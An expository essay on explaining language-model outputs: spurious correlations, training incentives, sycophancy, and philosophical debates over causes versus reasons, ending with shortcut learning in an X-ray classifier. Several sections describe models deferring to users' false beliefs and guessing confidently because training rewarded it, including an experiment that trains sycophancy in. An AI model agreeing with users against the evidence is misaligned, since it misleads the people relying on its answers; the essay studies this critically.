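# Why a trained model gives the output it does: spurious correlations, training pressures and sycophancy

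## What it means to explain a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every output has causes in the wording of the prompt, the computation between prompt and answer, and the data and rewards that developers used in training. Researchers study these causes largely because developers need to know what to change to remove an error. Many of their methods come from older work on causation in philosophy and statistics. Much of the research concerns spurious correlations, where a model relies on a pattern that held in its training data but is irrelevant to the task. Other work examines how training objectives push models towards outputs that score well, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user more than the user's statement justifies as evidence.

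One short exchange can involve all of these. A user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I right?" and the model outputs "Yes". The capital is Canberra, though Sydney is the largest city.

The exchange is fictional, and a current model would probably get it right. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters, produces "The capital of Australia is Canberra" in a sample from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). But related errors appear in real logs. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning about which city the Sydney Opera House is in. The reasoning includes the phrase "Sydney, which is the capital" and ends by placing the building in Petersham. In a log from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), the reasoning starts with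 Athens as the capital of Greece and ends with Thessaloniki. Neither prompt contained a user's mistaken opinion, so such errors need not come from deference to the user.

### Three candidate causes

One candidate explanation is plain association. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. Sydney and Australia often appear together in such text, and a model that relied on this would lean towards Sydney whatever the user believed. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, give a similar hypothetical example, in which "Canada" occurs with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" only 19 times, and the model names Toronto as the capital. They also found real cases. GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021, named Google as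 the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia, the correct answer in their dataset. Google occurred with Bell Labs about three times as often as Nokia did. The wrong word occurred with the subject more often than the right one in 38% of that model's failures, so most of the failures need some other explanation.

The remaining candidates mostly concern what happens after pretraining. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the pretrained network, or base model, as good at continuing text plausibly and unreliable at following instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically prompts paired with good responses. They then collect preference data: people compare responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give any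 response a score. In reinforcement learning the assistant generates responses, receives scores for them, and has its weights adjusted so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Researchers call the assistant the policy in this setting, because it fixes how probable each response is for each prompt. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.)

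Perhaps training rewarded confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model that developers tune to such tests will guess. Reward models can also encourage confidence because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they learn to favor confident, fluent answers from the people who supplied the comparisons.

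A model may also agree with a user because training rewarded agreement. If raters tend to favor responses that side with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and reinforcement learning will make it more common. This is the usual account of sycophancy, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) complicates it. The paper measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open model families. After fine-tuning on example responses, and before any preference data was used, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. The agreement may therefore come partly from earlier data, and the usual account may identify the wrong training stage.

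### Three questions in one

"Why did the model output 'Yes'?" runs together three requests for information.

Someone may want to know which feature of the prompt made the difference, such as the user's stated belief or just the presence of the word "Sydney". We call this feature an *input cause*, meaning that the output changes when the feature is changed and the rest of the prompt is held fixed.

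Someone else may want to know the *mechanism*, the process inside the network that led from that feature to the answer. As a network processes a prompt, each layer computes intermediate values, called activations, and passes them on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts, how they interact, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. One proposed mechanism for sycophancy is that the activations contain the correct answer but something later overrides it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) attributes this view to Wang and colleagues, who copied activations from one run of a model into another to see what effect they had.

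A third person wants to know what in training produced that process. The answer is a *training cause*, a property of the data or objective without which the model would not have acquired the behaviour.

Each candidate implies an answer to all three questions. The entries under "process" are conjectures about the Sydney case.

| Candidate | Feature of the prompt | Process inside the network | Property of training |
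|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The names "Australia" and "Sydney" | A strong link between the names outweighs the link to Canberra | Text that often mentions the two names together |
| Confidence | A question that invites a verdict | Signals of uncertainty have little effect on the output | Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" |
| Agreement | The user's stated belief | The user's claim overrides the stored answer | Raters or example dialogues that favour agreement |

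Philosophers made a similar distinction long before language models. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, separates triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the example of a thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat controls a heater and not a washing machine. To explain that, we have to go back to whoever wired the thermostat. In the Sydney case, the prompt is the triggering cause of the output and training is the structuring cause.

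Ludwig's account of the thermostat also shows why these explanations are compatible. The person who wired it helped cause tonight's heating by setting up the conditions under which a temperature drop turns on the heat. The heat would not have come on without both the wiring and the drop. Similarly, the user's wording can have produced the "Yes" while a particular set of activations carried its influence and fine-tuning on agreeable dialogues built the route. Someone who replies "no, it was the training data" to a person who has correctly identified the wording has misunderstood what that person was asking.

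Millière and Buckner call a common version of this mistake the redescription fallacy. It starts from the fact that pretraining rewards next-token prediction and concludes that predicting tokens is all a model does. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

Explanations compete when they answer the same question. Association and agreement are both proposed as the training cause that mattered, and one of these explanations may be wrong. They may also both be right, if a strong association with Sydney weakens the correct answer enough for the user's opinion to change the output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats explanations of false output based on grading and on raters' preferences as complementary in this way. A single kind of failure can also have more than one mechanism. A model may fail to state a fact because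 training never supplied it or because the prompt failed to elicit it, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) tests any proposed mechanism by whether it can distinguish these two cases.

### Causes as things one could change

All three questions use the same notion of cause. X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on this view, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) applies the idea to AI systems and adds that the change may be in the probability of Y. This matters because a language model can give different outputs to the same prompt on different runs, so an explanation often has to account for an increased probability of "Yes".

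To test whether the user's opinion caused the output, a researcher has to change the opinion alone. Suppose the researcher replaces the original prompt with "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", which removes the opinion but keeps the city and the country. If "Yes" becomes much less likely, the opinion was an input cause; if nothing changes, the names may be the cause. Even this comparison is slightly loose, because the original prompt asserts a false claim as well as revealing who believes it, and the claim can affect the output by itself. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes prompts that assert a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for Poland's capital. At least 80% of the time the models produced one of the two expected cities, sometimes the true one and sometimes the one from the prompt. Deference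 to a user's opinion can't explain the answer "London", because no user had expressed one.

Interventions on training follow the same logic but take more work. Looking for correlations in the data is easier. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), the best predictor of a model's accuracy on films and songs was how often the subject of a question occurs with its answer, with partial correlations up to 0.39. This fits the explanation that the model relies on association, but a correlation cannot rule out that some other property of well-documented facts makes them easier to learn. Separating the two explanations requires altering the data. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) includes a dataset for this purpose. It pairs fictional countries with fictional capitals and mixes in other names at random, so that co-occurrence alone no longer identifies the right city.

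*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment, following earlier work by Azarbal and colleagues, that deliberately creates a training cause of sycophancy. The model is trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user offers a correct answer and the assistant confirms it. Although nothing in these examples is false, the trained model confirms users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

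The simple test is known to miss a cause when a second one would have produced the same output. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) illustrates this with a standard case from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the window a moment later. The paper applies this to a lending system that rejects an applicant because their employment contract is too short, but would have rejected them over ethnicity had the contract been longer. The Sydney case could have the same structure. If association would produce "Yes" even without the user's opinion, deleting the opinion changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no tendency to agree. Researchers can avoid this mistake by varying both factors, separately and together.

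### Why this answer rather than that one

McDonnell's own remedy is to ask why the applicant was rejected *rather than accepted*. The short contract is not a complete answer to that question, because a longer one would not have led to acceptance. Explanations are contrastive in that they account for the difference between what happened and some alternative, so the choice of alternative determines which causes are relevant.

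How well each of the three candidates explains the Sydney answer depends on what that answer is contrasted with. Rewarded confidence may explain why the model output "Yes" rather than "I'm not sure", but not why it output "Yes" rather than "No, it's Canberra", which is just as confident. The user's opinion is a good candidate for explaining that second contrast. Association can help explain it too, and is the natural explanation when the model treats two users' guesses differently, for example by accepting Sydney and rejecting Wagga Wagga.

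Experimenters build such contrasts into their scoring. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compares each model's answer to a question before and after a user's wrong belief is added to the prompt, and counts three changes separately: from correct to incorrect, from uncertain to incorrect, and from correct to uncertain. The third change needs counting even though the model isn't agreeing with the user. If researchers counted only incorrect answers that match the user's belief, a fix that turned those answers into "uncertain" would look as good as one that preserved correct answers.

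An explanation also has to describe the cause at the right level of generality. McDonnell uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that pecks at all and only red patches is shown a scarlet one. "Because the patch was scarlet" is true but suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at crimson, while "because it was coloured" suggests that it would have pecked at blue. Explaining a model's output with "because the user wrote 'I think'" may be too narrow in the same way, if "I'm fairly sure" or "my teacher told me" would have had the same effect. Finding the right level of description requires testing several changes to the prompt's wording.

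### Correct answers need explaining too

Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra. Am I right?" and the model outputs "Yes". The answer is correct, but a process that agrees with whatever the user believes would also produce it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an arithmetic example of the same ambiguity. When a user claims that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model also gives 6, the paper labels the exchange genuine agreement. To show whether the model would have agreed regardless, the user would have to make a false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5.

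Association can produce correct answers as well. Kang and Choi ranked possible answers only by how often they occurred with the subject in the training text, without using a language model. When they limited the choices to answers of the right type, this count recovered about 60% of the facts, roughly as many as GPT-J 6B did. A good score on those facts is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing anything better than counting, though the result does not prove that GPT-J works by counting. One correct sentence also does not guarantee that the next will be correct. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a second model's sample also names Canberra as the capital, but then describes it as Australia's largest city and places it on the northern coast.

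A model can give a correct answer by following a bad rule, which Millière and Buckner describe as being right for the wrong reasons (whether a cause of an answer is also a reason for it is a separate question). In their example from grammar, a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun would give "is", but the same rule gives the correct verb in most simple sentences, because the nearest noun is the subject.

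The difference becomes visible under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. In the divisor experiment, every user in the training data was right, so confirming what the user said and checking the arithmetic led to the same outputs. Measuring accuracy on more examples of that kind could not have distinguished the two, so the researchers had to include examples in which the user was wrong.

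## Causes and reasons

A model can produce the correct verb by following a rule that matches each verb to the nearest noun. The rule then explains the output but does not justify it. This difference is easy to miss because people use the word "reason" for both a cause and a consideration in favour of doing something. Corrosion may be the reason a bridge collapsed, and it may also be a reason to close a bridge.

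### Three kinds of reason

In philosophy, a *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone notices it. In *Normative Reasons*, Logins connects such reasons with questions like "Why should I do this?" A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which someone bases an action or belief, and it can be a poor one. An *explanatory reason* is anything that helps explain what the person did, including causes the person knows nothing about.

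*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives an example that separates normative from motivating reasons. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood. His motivating reason is that the service will test his blood and tell him the result. But his doctor could test him just as well without putting patients at risk, so the normative reasons favour going to the doctor.

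The van also plays a tune that John associates with childhood holidays. He never consciously notices it, but he wouldn't have gone in without it. The tune is an explanatory reason for the donation, but it doesn't count in favour of donating or play any part in his thinking. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser treats most unconscious influences as "merely explanatory".

Schlosser also ranks explanations of action by how much they claim. The weakest kind cites any mental state that explains what the person did. A stronger kind cites mental states that also make the action rational. A still stronger kind claims that the person took something as a reason, and the strongest adds that it was a good reason. Much of the dispute about machines is over which of these kinds of explanation can apply to a model's output.

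### Why a motivating reason must also be a cause

In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, the consensus was that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. One argument was that reasons, unlike ordinary causes, justify actions.

Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that something can be both a justification and a cause. On his account, a person's reason for acting consists of a pro-attitude (such as a desire) and a belief that the action will serve it. His main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. John might also want to help patients and believe that giving blood does so, yet give blood only to get his test result.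 Both pairs of attitudes would make sense of the donation, but on Davidson's account the pair John acted on is the one that caused it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that only a causal account could distinguish the reason someone acted on from the others they had.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* disputes that last step. To explain why John acted on one reason rather than the other, a causal theorist has to add that it was motivationally stronger, and philosophers who reject the causal theory can add the same thing. Davidson's argument is therefore not a proof. It is still reasonable to require, at a minimum, that the reason for an answer played some part in producing it.

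Davidson later showed that causation is not enough either. In his 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip loosens and the man falls. They are a reason for letting go and they cause him to do it, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Brewer, retelling the case, concludes that the reason-giving relation is "causally irrelevant" to what happened.

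Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The climber's grip loosened because the thought frightened him, and an equally frightening thought that gave him every reason to hold tighter could have had the same effect. Davidson's theory therefore needs the belief and desire to cause the action "in the right way". Schlosser notes that some critics reject the theory because it doesn't explain what the right way is.

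### The same failures in a model

Suppose a prompt contains a passage about an invented country, Orvania, and asks whether its capital is Kessim or Dorvale. The passage includes the sentence "Kessim is the capital", so there is a normative reason to answer "Kessim". The model outputs "Kessim". Because the country is fictional, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

The model may output whichever city the question lists first. In that case the passage has no effect and, as with John's donation, a good reason was available but something else produced the result.

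Alternatively, the passage may cause the answer because it mentions Kessim four times and Dorvale once. This is closer to the climber's case. The sentence that supports the answer helps cause it, but only by supplying one of the four mentions, so "Kessim is not the capital" would have contributed just as much. A researcher who deleted the passage and saw the answer change would have found an input cause, but would be wrong to infer that the model had used the information in the passage.

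The parallel concerns only the causal structure. The climber had a belief and a desire, but whether a model has anything like them is disputed.

### Beliefs, aims and responsibility

That dispute began with systems simpler than today's language models, such as classifiers that approve loans or rank job applicants. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain the outputs of such systems when their workings are too complex to follow. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a complex model refuses Steve a loan. LIME, one of the field's best-known methods, builds a simple linear model that would also have refused him and reports its coefficients. Steve might learn from them that a higher income would have changed the result. Another applicant would get different coefficients, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere.

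SHAP, a related method, divides the credit for a prediction among the input features by averaging what each one adds. In one illustration, Alice adds $10 to a shared taxi fare if she calls the car first and $5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, $7.50.

Neither method identifies anything the model treated as a reason for its output. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) lists other kinds of explanation for such outputs, including comparisons with similar cases and mathematical facts about the algorithm, but these don't identify such a reason either.

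Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explaining model decisions in terms of beliefs and aims. People explain even official decisions this way. They might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, without describing the activity of her neurons. Zerilli puts human beings in the same class of opaque systems as complex neural networks. He argues that such an explanation is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it also tracks how the system behaves.

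The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Predicting a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits would be far too slow. If we assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, we can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four.

The requirement to track behaviour is harder to meet than the chess example suggests. "It believes the passage and aims to answer correctly" predicts the Orvania answer, but so does "it counts mentions". Both explanations will often predict the same answer when a passage mentions the capital more than other cities. To justify the first over the second, we need cases where their predictions differ. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also rejects the comparison with human opacity, because people who give reasons for a decision regulate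 their later conduct to fit those reasons, and systems that explain AI outputs do not.

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) calls for reason explanations so that people can take responsibility for decisions. In its example, a company's automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last and excludes her. Her race may have influenced the ranking, but perhaps no one can fairly be blamed. The paper argues that someone should be answerable, partly because the prospect of blame encourages care. This often requires a person to make the final decision, here the human resources manager, Herbert. He can't be responsible for a decision he doesn't understand, so he needs an explanation of the system's recommendation.

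Baum and colleagues think that reasons are especially suitable as explanations when Herbert disagrees with the system. Each may have information that the other lacks, and Herbert can't combine this information if he sees only a ranking. The argument shows that knowing the system's reasons would be useful, but not that the system has any, which the paper treats as a further problem. An accurate list of what raised and lowered April's score might also serve Herbert's purpose, since he could judge for himself which items count for or against her.

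Babic and colleagues would stop asking for motivating reasons. They point out that an appeals court reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't investigate what actually motivated the judge. Similarly, if an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, they would ask whether need, likely benefit and fairness support the placement. The answer may satisfy the patient, but a developer who wants to know whether the next placement will also be defensible has to find out what causes the algorithm's placements.

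### Graff's dilemma

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum and colleagues are mistaken. His argument has the following structure:

1. There are two main families of views about reason explanations: causal or dispositional views, and interpretative views.
2. On causal or dispositional views, the agent's states must ground the normative attitudes characteristic of motivating reasons.
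3. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such attitudes.
4. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.
5. Black-box models, and the methods that explain them, do not meet these conditions.

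He concludes that causal explanations are a better fit, and that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on these systems too much.

The division into two families may not cover every view. *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers a "minimal and formal" alternative to Davidson's account. But the alternative gives little support to defenders of machine reasons, because it also gives a central place to the agent's own reasons.

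The demand for a normative attitude is more open to challenge. Schlosser supports it because he thinks that acting for a reason involves taking something to count in favour of the action, and people can want something without seeing anything worthwhile in it. He criticises a simpler view, on which a suitable desire and belief are enough if they cause the action in the right way. Someone who holds that view can reject the demand, but still has to find something in a loan classifier that qualifies as a desire. The training objective isn't enough by itself, because it belongs to the procedure that produced the classifier, and the finished network need not represent it.

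Graff says it is "unclear" how a model's states could ground such an attitude, which challenges his opponents to explain how but doesn't rule it out. The challenge is persuasive for the loan classifier. A positive weight on income is a disposition to raise the score when income rises. Treating income as a consideration in favour of the loan would require more, such as discounting it on learning that the payslips are forged. A classifier with a fixed list of inputs may have no way to receive that information.

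On the interpretative side, suppose Steve asks why his debts counted against him. LIME can show how much they mattered. A loan officer could add that debts make repayment less likely and that the bank wants its money back. Zerilli could attribute the same belief and aim to the model, so the dispute is over Graff's requirement that the answer be *accurate*. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. For Graff, there must be some further fact that makes the attribution right or wrong.

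His last premise combines a claim about models with a claim about methods. If LIME can't answer Steve's question, then LIME doesn't provide reasons, which is enough for the conclusion in Graff's title. But this leaves open whether some models have reasons that a better method could find.

Buijsman would also object to Graff's positive proposal. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, he argues that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, and that explanations of them are therefore non-causal. This view fits the abstract function from inputs to outputs. But a developer can change the prompt given to a running system and observe a different output, which is enough for a causal explanation in the sense used here.

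### Do language models escape the argument?

Graff's argument concerns black-box models and separate methods for explaining them. A user can ask a language model directly why debt matters to a loan, and it will give the loan officer's answer. The user can also tell it that the payslips were forged, because it accepts any text as input. A language model therefore avoids two of the obstacles that a loan classifier faces.

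A model's stated reasons must still be accurate. They may be good normative reasons for an answer that had a different cause. For example, a model may pick a city because it was listed first, then cite the passage about Orvania. Experiments are needed to determine whether written reasoning reports the actual causes. Language models therefore fall outside the class of systems the argument describes more easily than they meet its standard for reasons.

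Some philosophers would ask for more than accuracy. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments. Someone who gives a reason can lose the right to a claim when it conflicts with another, and is bound by how they repair or withdraw what they said.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have such commitments. His main conclusion is that they are not morally responsible. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, which requires both the capacity to take one's actions as one's own and *intrinsic intentionality*, which means having states that are about something for the system itself and not only for its users. A person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature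 is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet holds that language models, like thermometers, lack intrinsic intentionality.

He adds that a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure then selects one. He considers the resulting variation between runs randomness rather than a choice between alternatives. Reasoning models may generate several solutions and select the most frequent, which he also regards as statistical selection.

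The point about randomness rebuts a bad argument for agency, but it doesn't show that models lack agency. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet's conclusion would be the same. His case rests on the claim that the models lack intrinsic intentionality, which he supports partly by saying that training captures statistical regularities and not meaning. That inference risks what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. His account of training is also incomplete, because he writes that sampling is not used during training, but reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from the model.

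A functionalist would reply that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes. On this view, a system is committed to "Kessim is the capital" if it has a state that it forms on good evidence, uses to draw further conclusions, and gives up when the evidence turns against it. A model with such a state would therefore have the commitment, and random sampling at the last step is no more of an objection than noise in a human nervous system.

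The reply depends on evidence that models have such states, and some evidence suggests they don't. A model that switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one when a user expresses a wrong belief isn't holding to its claims in the way a commitment requires. Keshet could also accept all the evidence about roles but deny that a role is enough for meaning, and experiments on behaviour can't settle that disagreement. His conclusion about responsibility doesn't settle whether models have reasons either, since a small child can act for a reason without being morally responsible.

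### Reading neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat each neuron as an epistemic reason (a reason to believe something) and calculate how strongly it favours a given proposition.

The account starts with a set of situations called possible worlds. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, each world is an image with its correct label. A proposition such as "the image shows a 3" is the set of worlds in which it is true. A reason is a list of numbers, one for each world, giving how strongly the reason favours that world being the actual one. To read a neuron as a reason, a researcher runs every image through the network and records the neuron's activation for each one.

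A reason then changes probabilities. If *b* gives the initial probability of each world *w*, a reason *x* multiplies *b*(*w*) by e^*x*(*w*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which *x* favours a proposition *A* is

½ × log(odds of *A* after the change ÷ odds of *A* before it).

In an example with four equally likely images, two are 3s, so the odds of a 3 start at 1 to 1. A neuron has activation 1 on the 3s and 0 on the others. After the change, each 3 has a weight of e, about 2.72, and each other image a weight of 1, so the odds are 2.72 to 1 and the strength is 0.5. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention a neuron with a strength of 2.36 for "the image shows a 3", which multiplies the odds by about 112. A single neuron can favour several propositions, and adding the lists for several neurons gives the reason for the group.

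They tested the method on LeNet, a classic digit-recognition network, using 1,024 images not used in training. Neurons in later layers favoured or opposed particular digits more strongly than neurons in earlier ones. To check that these strengths corresponded to causes, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly opposed it, and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. This changed the network's answer every time for every digit except 1. Making the network output a chosen digit was harder. Changing the 20 neurons that most strongly favoured that digit worked about 60% of the time, with 3, 4 and 9 as exceptions.

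These interventions are evidence that the neurons help cause the output. Whether the neurons are also reasons depends on what "reason" means. The formula measures how far an activation should shift the beliefs of someone who knows how activations and labels correlate in the chosen set of worlds. If every 3 in the set had a watermark, a neuron that detected watermarks would strongly favour "the image shows a 3", although a watermark has no bearing on what digit someone wrote. Adding 3s without watermarks to the set would reduce the strength of that reason. The method also assigns propositions and strengths to neurons without showing that the network takes anything to count in favour of its answer, and Graff's argument requires that attitude.

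### A test that leaves machine minds aside

Researchers can ask a more limited question, which is whether an output is *reason-responsive*. An output is reason-responsive if the probability of each answer over many runs changes when the support for that answer changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant things change.

The Orvania example needs two edits. The first replaces "Kessim is the capital" with "Dorvale is the capital" and changes nothing else, so Kessim is still mentioned more often. The second keeps the original sentence and adds several sentences about Dorvale's football club, so Dorvale is mentioned most often. The table shows the answers that three simple processes would produce.

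| Passage | Supported answer | Uses the statement about the capital | Counts mentions | Always outputs "Kessim" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kessim | Kessim | Kessim | Kessim |
| Capital changed to Dorvale | Dorvale | Dorvale | Kessim | Kessim |
| Football club added | Kessim | Kessim | Dorvale | Kessim |

All three processes are correct on the original passage. The process that always outputs "Kessim" gives the same answer when irrelevant details change, so stability alone is not enough. Sensitivity alone is not enough either, because a process that switched cities after any edit would get the changed capital right. The corresponding edits to April's application would change her qualifications but not her race, and then her race but not her qualifications.

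The researcher has to decide before the experiment what counts as support for an answer, and this is a normative judgement that the results can't settle. The judgement is easy for a football club, but harder when a user writes that they grew up in Orvania and that its capital is Dorvale, because the user's claim is some evidence and a reasonable answer might give it weight.

A model can also pass by using a cue that happened to accompany the support in every prompt tested. For example, a model that picks the city nearest to the word "capital" could get all three rows right but fail on "Kessim is no longer the capital". More varied edits make this less likely but don't rule it out.

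The test measures a pattern across prompts, so it does not show what produced a particular answer. A model that usually uses the passage may have just picked the first city in the list this time, as John could have had a good reason for giving blood but acted for a different one.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a model has motivating reasons. A thermostat passes a narrow version of it, since it turns the heater on when the temperature drops and doesn't respond when someone repaints the room. Few people would say that the thermostat regards the cold as a reason for heating.

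## Spurious correlations and why training picks them up

A process that counts how often a passage mentions each city will find the capital in many real passages, because writers tend to mention capitals a lot. Training on such passages therefore rewards counting almost as much as using the sentence that states the answer. Researchers call this kind of pattern a *spurious correlation*. A model that relies on the pattern instead of the features its developers intended it to use has learned a *shortcut*. The training examples that fit the pattern are the *majority group*, and the exceptions are the *minority group*. A model that uses a shortcut can have high average accuracy while getting almost every exception wrong.

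### A marker on an X-ray

In an early case from radiology, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

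A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on each hospital separately, where identifying the hospital can't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained at one hospital alone. Much of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

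Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new images from those hospitals than a network trained on equal rates, but it did no better on images from Indiana.

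### What makes a correlation spurious?

Most people would call the token a spurious feature, but they could mean at least three things by it.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes such associations as coincidental or due to some external variable.

By this definition the token is spurious, because moving it would not change whether the patient has pneumonia, and the two go together because of the hospital. The definition has to allow for causes in both directions, since a shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for studying shortcuts, does this by calling a feature non-causal only if it neither causes the class nor results from it.

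A feature can be useful for predicting something it doesn't cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, and neither affects the other, but a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness and would probably continue to do so. They also found that machine learning researchers rarely define spurious correlations causally, with very few doing so in the 65 papers of their first round of reading. Researchers more often asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it could do harm.

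The question about new data leads to a second definition, on which a feature is spurious if its relation to the answer changes from one setting to another. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, make this exact. For each possible classifier, take its error in whichever setting it does worst. The ideal classifier is the one whose worst error is smallest:

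*h*\* = argmin over *h* of (max over settings *D* of the error of *h* in *D*).

The features this classifier uses are *invariant*, and the rest are spurious. Whether the token is spurious therefore depends on the list of settings. It is spurious if the list includes Indiana, but if the network will only ever run at Mount Sinai and the NIH, and their pneumonia rates stay the same, the token is a stable and helpful predictor.

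*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) examines a much stricter rule that some researchers have proposed for text. Under this rule, a single feature is spurious if knowing it alone makes some answers more likely than others. The word "excellent" in a film review would be spurious, because most reviews that contain it are positive. The argument for the rule is that "excellent" predicts praise only as long as phrases like "not excellent" are rare, and a model that depends on negation being rare hasn't mastered the language. Under an alternative rule, a feature is spurious if changing it wouldn't change the right answer. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" often does change the right answer, so the word is not spurious under that rule.

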